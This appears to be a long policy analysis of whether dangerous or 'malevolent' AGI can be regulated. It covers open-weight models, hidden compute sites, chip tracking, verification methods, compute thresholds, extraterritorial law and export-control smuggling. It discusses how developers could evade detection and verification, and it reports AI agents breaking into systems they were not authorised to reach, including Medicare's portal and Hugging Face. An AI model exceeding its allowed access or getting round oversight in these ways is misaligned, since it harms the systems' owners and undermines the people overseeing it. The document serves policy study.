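A malicious group that trained its own model would have to spend millions of dollars and would still get something worse than the best models on the market. Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper. The researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who removed the safeguards from Meta's model spent about $200, compared with $6 million in the earlier example.

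Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, an attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's.

The group would have even more reason to choose an open model if it feared discovery. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, add safeguards when somebody finds a way around the old ones, or withdraw the model altogether. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options once it publishes the weights.

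No law can undo the release of a model that anyone can download. A government could order Moonshot or Meta to take the model off its website, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. If they were ordered to delete them, those with the worst intentions would have the most reason to refuse. A court might punish the developer, which would at least discourage the next release.

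Regulation can still apply before a developer makes a model's weights public. It could require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, leave certain material out of its training data, or give defenders access some months before everyone else. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as useful because it gives people time to fix weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers can use the same abilities freely. If the lag is four to seven months, a compulsory three-month wait before publication would extend it to seven to ten months.

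The case of Kimi K3 shows both what such a rule could do and why it might fail. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment on 23 July, so testers can learn a good deal about a model before its weights are published and it becomes impossible to recall. In one attempt out of ten, the model completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and a one-in-ten success rate against it is little cause for concern. Even if the result had been alarming, neither institute could have ordered a Chinese company to wait.

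Critics have a strong case here, because an American rule that stopped American companies from publishing weights would barely inconvenience a malicious group. The best open models are mostly Chinese. In Epoch's May figures, Kimi K2.6 scored almost 11 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The rule might also leave honest researchers and small businesses more dependent on Chinese models.

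An American rule might have some effect on Chinese models through the companies that distribute them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, an American company. If Hugging Face had to refuse models that failed a safety test, those models would be harder for casual users to get, but a determined group would find another copy.

For now, the danger from open-weight models is that someone uses one to attack a hospital or a power grid, or to get advice about a disease. None is anywhere near capable of taking over the world, as a malevolent AGI might be. But if open models stay about six months behind closed ones, the first AGI might have an open equivalent before anyone has learned to control either.

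### Which side each kind of malevolence favours

Supporters of regulation have their strongest case when "malevolent" means an AGI with goals its developer did not intend. As things stand, one of about five American companies will probably build the first such system, and a law can reach all of them. These companies' agents have already done things the companies did not intend, and good intentions do not prevent this kind of accident.

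When the danger is that someone will misuse an AGI, how well regulation works depends on who holds the weights. Regulation can work well on closed models, because a law can require their developers to do what Anthropic did when it noticed the hackers, and to guard the weights against theft. With open models, regulation works only before release and only on publishers within its reach. The critics' objection is much stronger for open models, at least while Chinese companies are willing to give away models nearly as good as the ones Americans sell.

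If a "malevolent" AGI means one built to do harm, the critics are right that its builder would not feel bound by a licence requirement. But the people who most want to build one seem to be the least able to. A law that kept dangerous weights secure would do more to stop them than a law against training their own models. A hostile government is the exception, because it could order a capable company to build the system, and no foreign regulator could stop it.

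For the next few years, accidents at the leading companies are probably a greater danger than a malicious developer working in secret, though that could change as training becomes cheaper. Whichever company is ahead will encounter each new danger first. Others will encounter it a few months later with fewer precautions, and they may have learned from the leader only how to build the model.

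## Whether a hidden developer can be found

Building an AGI in secret takes a great deal of computing power, so the chance of catching a hidden developer depends on whether anyone can notice the computers. Koonin thinks nobody can. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to start an AI programme, and that a bedroom or a bunker could serve as the laboratory.

A developer that rented chips for a large training run would spend enough for the company renting them out to notice. At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H100 chip (400 trillion useful operations a second and $2 an hour), a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1.4 billion. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that deals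 between AI companies and cloud companies are sometimes secret. But a cloud company knows about its own deals, and a government could make it report them.

A developer who didn't want to rent computing power would have to buy thousands of chips, house them and keep them cool. Training a powerful model is an industrial process, and governments have several ways to look for it, though copying a finished model may leave no trace.

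### Following new chips from the factory

Officials could track chips most easily before they are sold, because so few companies can make them. Production starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the world's most advanced processors. An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC dominates this work too.

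*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how governments could use this concentration. Inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Governments would normally forbid anyone to send chips, or the machines that make them, anywhere else. They would also halt production at any factory whose output they could not follow. If these measures failed, they could stop all production, since only a handful of plants would have to close.

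AI chips are a fairly close equivalent of the uranium that nuclear inspectors can monitor, though Koonin thinks AI has no such equivalent. Someone might steal some chips but could not secretly make more, because a factory for the most advanced ones is too large and complex to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks a simpler way to make them is unlikely to appear soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. The main obstacle to tracking chips is political, because nobody could track every new one without help from China, which makes some AI chips of its own.

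### Finding the chips already in use

Tracking new chips does not cover the millions that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore divide enforcement of a computing limit into three problems: preventing forbidden training on monitored chips, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips at undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail before efforts to control monitored chips or track new ones. Officials can control a monitored chip wherever it is, by cutting off its power if necessary, and can track new chips even if a buyer wants only a few. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals paid less attention to finding hidden sites and tracking new chips than to controlling chips in monitored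 sites. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants governments to reduce existential risks, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

The problems also affect one another. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, officials would need to search for existing sites only once, when the agreement began. Any site they missed would have only the chips it already had.

Ownership records would give the search a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch puts Google's quarter of the world total at 5 million H100-equivalents.

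Few of those other owners are likely to be secret laboratories. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that want their own computers, and scientific institutes. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden site, which is probably smaller because the missing chips probably have more than one owner. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and used as much power as 250,000 households. A hidden site with a million chips would be hard to overlook.

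Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate only 15% of all AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above because they need so much cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses at least 10 megawatts (MW) of power, nearly all of which turns into heat. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but buildings that small rarely have so much cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that officials could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

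The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This shows that large sites can be found, but it hardly establishes the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may have better methods.

However, nobody had hidden the sites in that test. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a developer tried hard to conceal it, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They call their evidence on deliberate concealment very uncertain.

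Electricity records can help narrow the search, but they rarely identify a hidden developer conclusively, because a steady demand of 10 MW could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would also have to rule out legitimate data centres. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but there are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

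Satellite images can also expose false statements about publicly known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with companies' announcements and found that the two did not always match.

People may reveal a secret site even if its buildings do not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that within a year governments could use spies, whistleblowers and interviews to find such sites. If each member of staff had a 1% chance of exposing a secret project in any year, a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, but one with 20 staff would have only an 18% chance. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so others might notice if several of the best disappeared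 into a secret programme.

A government would be much better than a private group at keeping such a project secret. It could refuse inspections, control the electricity company and punish anyone who talked. The methods for finding hidden sites therefore work best against criminals and cults, which are also the developers least able to afford 10,000 chips.

### What a hidden site could do

A site with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second in total. It would need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It would take a hundred times as long to reach 10²⁷, which is about eight years. The same calculation for other sites gives these times:

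| H100-equivalents at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Whether an undetected site matters therefore depends heavily on how much computation a dangerous model needs. If it needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with 10,000 chips would probably give up or get caught before finishing. Finishing within a year would take about 80,000 chips, and a site that size is difficult to hide. If a dangerous model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips could train it in a month, and satellites are not much use for finding a site that small.

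Supporters of regulation disagree about how much training compute to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a fixed limit. Two, including *Keep the Future Human*, set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and the draft treaty at 10²⁴. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits that nobody knows how much training would make a model particularly dangerous, and says the treaty's drafters chose a low number to be careful.

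That choice makes the treaty much harder to enforce. To stop anyone from reaching its limit in secret, the treaty would forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a dangerous training run would be unlikely if everyone obeyed the rule. But sixteen H100s cost only about $500,000 in total in 2025, and no satellite could find them, so officials would have to rely on sales records and informers.

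A strict limit on known developers also makes a hidden site more valuable. While companies can openly train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, someone who secretly uses 10²⁵ will probably get a model well behind the best. If a treaty held everyone else to 10²⁴, the same model might be the most capable in the world. Governments therefore need better detection for a strict cap than for a law that only requires safety tests.

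### Checking what known chips are doing

Koonin's example of a training run that looks like a weather forecast raises a real difficulty, but it concerns a data centre that officials can already find. Satellites can show the building and its cooling equipment but not the programs on its computers, so inspectors need information from inside.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how one government could check another's use of thousands of chips over several months. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and proposed six layers of verification:

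- Security features inside the chips could record what each chip computes.
- Devices on the cables between chips, called network taps, could sample the data that passes and compare it with what the developer claims to be doing.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs to see whether the chips were doing more work than the developer had declared.
- Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward staff who report violations.
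- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
- Intelligence agencies could use their own spies and intercepted messages.

Inspectors could require a developer who claims to have run a weather forecast to prove it. They could pick a few moments of the run at random, repeat the calculations on computers they trust, and check whether the results roughly match. The developer would control what information the inspectors received, so they might learn only whether the developer had passed. This matters because companies and governments won't readily show their best models to a rival.

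Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Building the checks into the chips would reveal the most about what the chips do, but also has the worst security problems. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security feature that had a high security certification. If a flaw like this turned up in 4 million AI chips, replacing them could cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think developers will probably be able to get around both the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

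The three methods that rely on people could start much sooner, because governments already use similar ones in other fields. Their reliability is harder to judge, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Baker and colleagues intend each layer to work without the others, so that a violator would have to defeat all six. But every layer has to cover both known and hidden data centres. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of catching forbidden work at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. A sensible violator would use a hidden site, so the chance of catching them would be about 30%, and better sensors in known data centres would hardly change that.

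Baker and colleagues warn that these checks could also do harm by leaking secrets, hindering research and giving too much power to whoever controls them. They therefore propose checking only very large amounts of computing, which would leave small businesses and people with home computers alone. This limit is reasonable as long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips.

### How thresholds age

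Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and efficiency improves threefold each year, it will take a ninth as much after two years. At the higher rates that some researchers have estimated, it falls much further:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 29 days |
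|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 280 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer who needs a site large enough for satellites to find could soon use a smaller one that satellites would probably miss. At the fastest rate, the developer could do the work at home with three chips. Better chips also make detection harder, because the same amount of computing fits into a smaller building.

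Regulators could lower the threshold in response, but the rules would then cover more and more developers who pose no danger. Barnett thinks enforcement through computing power would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer graphics chip.

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study that found improvement by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares 179 models by combining their scores on 38 tests into one scale, and gives somewhat higher estimates than earlier research. Test scores can reflect improvements in the data or in the later stages of training that a narrower study of the initial training would miss.

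The estimated rate of progress also depends on which models are compared. Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek came close to matching it with only about a hundredth of the computation. This could suggest very rapid progress, but xAI may have used far more computation than it needed, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models. Comparing two other models from the same months might suggest almost no progress.

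*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the improvement in AI algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Both changes save more computing power at larger scales, so part of what looked like steady improvement over time may have come from developers using bigger computers.

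If this is right, small hidden sites will benefit less from new methods than the table suggests. A method that saves nine-tenths of the work in a huge data centre might save only half on a thousand chips. But this may not hold, because the next important discovery might help small developers just as much.

A hidden developer would also have to compete with companies whose training runs keep growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year. Unless a cap stops that growth, a developer limited to 10,000 chips will fall further behind the leaders even as his own models improve. He will not be the first to build an AGI, but he may still build a dangerous one later, when the method is well known.

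### Training across many sites

A developer could also try to divide the work among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Ten thousand chips would make 625 groups of 16, each within the draft treaty's limit.

Each chip in a training run processes a different part of the data, and the chips must keep combining their results. Inside a data centre, they do this over fast cables. Connections between distant sites are much slower, so the chips may sit idle for a lot of the time. Researchers are working on methods that exchange less data, which could reduce the delay.

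According to Barnett, writing in August 2026, developers cannot yet train a catastrophically dangerous model across small, unmonitored sites, though better methods might make this possible. A small group would have to obtain the chips, run hundreds of sites and keep everyone involved quiet, which seems impractical today. A government could manage the logistics more easily, but might find it simpler to hide one large site.

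If the methods improved, regulators could limit how much memory a small site may have, since large models need a lot of it. They could also reduce the number of chips allowed at an unmonitored site, ask internet providers to look for regular data exchanges between sites, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett notes that a capable opponent might defeat checks on internet traffic, and that lower limits on chips would intrude on many more people.

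### How long detection could work

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and the largest site that could stay hidden has 10,000 H100-equivalents. The site could train the model in a month once the requirement had fallen to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take a little over four years if efficiency improved threefold each year, two and a half years at sixfold, and just over one year at sixtyfold. A developer willing to let the training run take a year could start sooner, after about two years at the slowest rate and six months at the fastest.

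These times depend on guesses about how much computation a dangerous model needs and how many chips someone can hide. At the slowest rate, officials have two more years if a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP, and two fewer if someone can hide 100,000 chips. Detection will probably work for a few years against private developers, and less reliably against a government. It may already be too late for detection to prevent every dangerous use of AI, since some weapons or hacking tools may need much less computation than an AGI.

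Tracking new chips would help most. It would stop hidden developers from adding newer and faster chips, though not from using better methods. Governments could also register the chips that companies already own, while most of those chips are still in large data centres. Barnett expects AI chips to spread more widely if nobody acts, and thinks this would be difficult to reverse. He favours strict limits, but a register would be useful for milder laws too.

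Slowing the improvement in methods would have a larger effect but also much greater drawbacks. If efficiency rose by only 50% a year instead of tripling, the four years in the example would become eleven. The draft treaty would ban some AI research for this reason. Baker and colleagues mention the narrower option of restricting experiments that need a lot of computing power. Either rule would be hard to enforce, because a researcher can have a good idea without using any chips. Enforcement would be even harder if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

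Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. That time would be less useful against a superintelligence that no defence could stop.

Officials also have to find a developer before it finishes training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If officials found the data centre later, they could seize every chip, but they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

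## How far one country's law reaches beyond its borders

Even if a government finds a dangerous developer abroad, it may have no power over it. A parliament can pass laws about what people do anywhere in the world, but its country's police and courts can act only at home unless another government helps. In practice, a country influences foreign developers mainly by withholding or seizing what they need, such as customers, chips, money and staff.

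In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia has no frontier developer of its own to inspect, but OpenAI has Australian customers and presumably wants to keep them.

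### What a government can withhold

The simplest way for a country to regulate foreign developers is to set conditions on selling to its residents. This works on any company that wants those customers, wherever it is based, but not on a developer with nothing to sell there, such as a foreign army, a criminal group or a company that keeps its best model for its own use.

Controls on chips and cloud services reach further, because even a developer with no customers needs computers. But they don't reach anyone who already has enough chips, can get them from another country, or only wants to run a model someone else has trained.

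A government can also forbid its own citizens and companies to help a foreign developer. In 2022 the United States began requiring Americans, including those living in China, to get a licence before supporting certain advanced chip factories there. An engineer who ignored the rule risked punishment when she returned home. Since January 2025 American investors have generally been barred from funding Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such rules have little effect on a developer that can find staff and money at home, as a large state can.

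### What the main laws require

The European Union and two American states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. The White House accord of September 2026 covers similar subjects but is not a law.

| Measure | Developers covered | Largest penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
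| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | None stated | Signed September 2026 |

Koonin lists the New York law among those that took effect in 2026, but it does not apply until 1 January 2027.

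The EU's law has the widest reach. It applies to a company in San Francisco or Beijing once it puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and a developer outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there. Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. All but some open-weight developers must also document how their models work. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also test the model, reduce any serious risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

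A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it, which may matter more to a company than a fine. But it has had these powers only since August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

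The EU's law has two gaps that matter for existential risk. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. Its obligations also depend on a developer offering a model in Europe, so a company that trained a superintelligence for its own research would generally have none. Europeans would still be in as much danger as everyone else if the superintelligence escaped.

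California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty covers some of what the EU's law doesn't cover. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report dangers. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

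California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into a computer system without hurting anyone. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the Californian and European rules and found that neither makes developers report near misses. Görgen reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law, which was not written for AI.

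The penalties are also small. Training Grok 4 cost about $700 million by the earlier estimate, and California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.14% of that. The fine alone gives a company little reason to comply, though one worried about its reputation may still do so.

All these laws use training compute to decide whom to cover, so they could exempt a capable foreign model. The DeepSeek model that nearly matched Grok 4 was trained with too little compute to reach any threshold in the table. The European Commission can apply its stricter rules to a model below its threshold, but California and New York would have to change their thresholds to cover one.

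### Whether European rules change models sold elsewhere

When the EU adopted strict rules on personal data, many companies followed them worldwide because running two systems would have cost more. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. If the same happened with AI, a European safety rule would protect people in countries that had no such rule.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether the EU's rules for AI models will change what companies do outside Europe. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more paperwork, because building the model is the expensive part and keeping two sets of documents costs little. Iradukunda points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would cost so much that companies that sign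 the code would probably follow it everywhere.

Both can be right about different duties. A company can publish a summary of its training data without changing the model. But if European rules led the company to remove dangerous biology from that data, users everywhere would benefit unless it trained a separate version for other markets. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for precautions taken early in training. It does not reach developers who avoid the European market.

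### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

According to Görgen, the accord the companies agreed to in September encourages them to introduce internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which is the company's own board, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained. No public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

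A company can refuse to sign the accord, or sign it and do nothing, and the government has no stated way to respond. The accord could still be useful if auditors find problems that boards want to fix.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties introduced in July, may be the most important proposal for this dispute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would require audits and incident reports and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging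 Face.

The bill could also remove some protection. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original text would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

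Democrats won both houses of Congress in November but are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The White House has opposed even mild rules. Its June order on testing frontier models is voluntary and, as Koonin notes, rules out any reading that would allow compulsory licences. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable" in February, and that the bill died in the state senate.

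### Export controls as a test

The United States has tried much harder to keep advanced chips from China than to regulate its own developers. Its export controls are the best available evidence of how well one country can restrain developers abroad who do not want to comply.

American export controls reach foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under American export law if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as nearly all makers of advanced chips do. The maker may then need an American licence to sell to a Chinese customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, added more rules of this kind in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Foreign companies generally obey because they could otherwise lose access to the American technology they depend on.

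The controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but until recently those companies could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as a result, with new data centres serving customers in China.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets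 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those going to American companies that report the shipments.

The rule still applies to chips after they leave the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia already has the chips, its owner still needs American permission to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. A refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

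At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵. The limit would therefore make it hard to train a leading model at one rented site, but not a smaller model. Connected data centres that share work count as one site, so a company could not avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them, though it might try to hide the connection.

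The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now says that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a good reason to sue.

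### How much smuggling gets through

Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reports that smugglers had taken nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 allows for undetected smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

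China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the difference is weaker evidence of it than an intercepted shipment.

In the largest known server-smuggling case to be prosecuted, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, the smugglers repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that they allegedly diverted at least $510 million of servers in a few weeks of 2025. Prosecutors say the smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive an inspector,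 and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them.

One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Another, Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third is still a fugitive, which illustrates how hard it is to punish someone who stays abroad. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. American authorities have also arrested the owner of a California technology company over the alleged smuggling of more than $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

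At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the earlier figures, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 chips, more than enough for a hidden site with 10,000. The money and demand in these cases appear to have come from a large national industry, so they don't show that a cult could do the same. But the inspectors were looking for physical goods with serial numbers, which should be easier to trace than a program.

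Officials can also be slow to act on what they know. In 2024, American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. The Commerce Department did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until November 2026, after newspapers had reported that a former executive was suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed says it obeys American export rules, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that the restriction does not prove a crime.

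The government can open a larger gap in the controls than smugglers do by approving sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If those chips were about as powerful as an H100, that would be more than smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025. None had been shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China. This suggests that the controls depend at least as much on a government's willingness to restrict sales as on its ability to detect smuggling.

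### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which uses figures from 2025, adds that Huawei's chips were divided among many developers and often had defects. This made training at the largest scale much harder, though not impossible.

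But Chinese models remain only months behind American ones. The controls have limited China's computing power more than the capability of its models, partly because Chinese researchers can learn from American models and make better use of the chips they have. The shortage of chips may also have led them to find more efficient methods, which make compute thresholds less useful.

The controls also give Chinese developers no direct reason to be more careful, because they deny chips to a company regardless of how thoroughly it tests its models. The United States could instead offer chip licences to foreign developers that accepted inspections and safety tests. Developers would then have a reason to comply, since they could lose their access to chips if they were caught cheating. But chips licensed to Chinese developers would add to a military rival's computing power, and inspectors might not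 notice if a company later broke its promises.

### Whether a laboratory could leave

Koonin describes three ways to escape supervision: moving abroad, spreading work over several countries, and publishing a model. These would be very different decisions for a company.

Companies often threaten to leave a market over regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to do so. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California bill, which the governor later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stayed in San Francisco under SB 53, but this is a weak test of such threats because SB 53 requires much less than the vetoed bill. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, now warns that conflicting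 state laws could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

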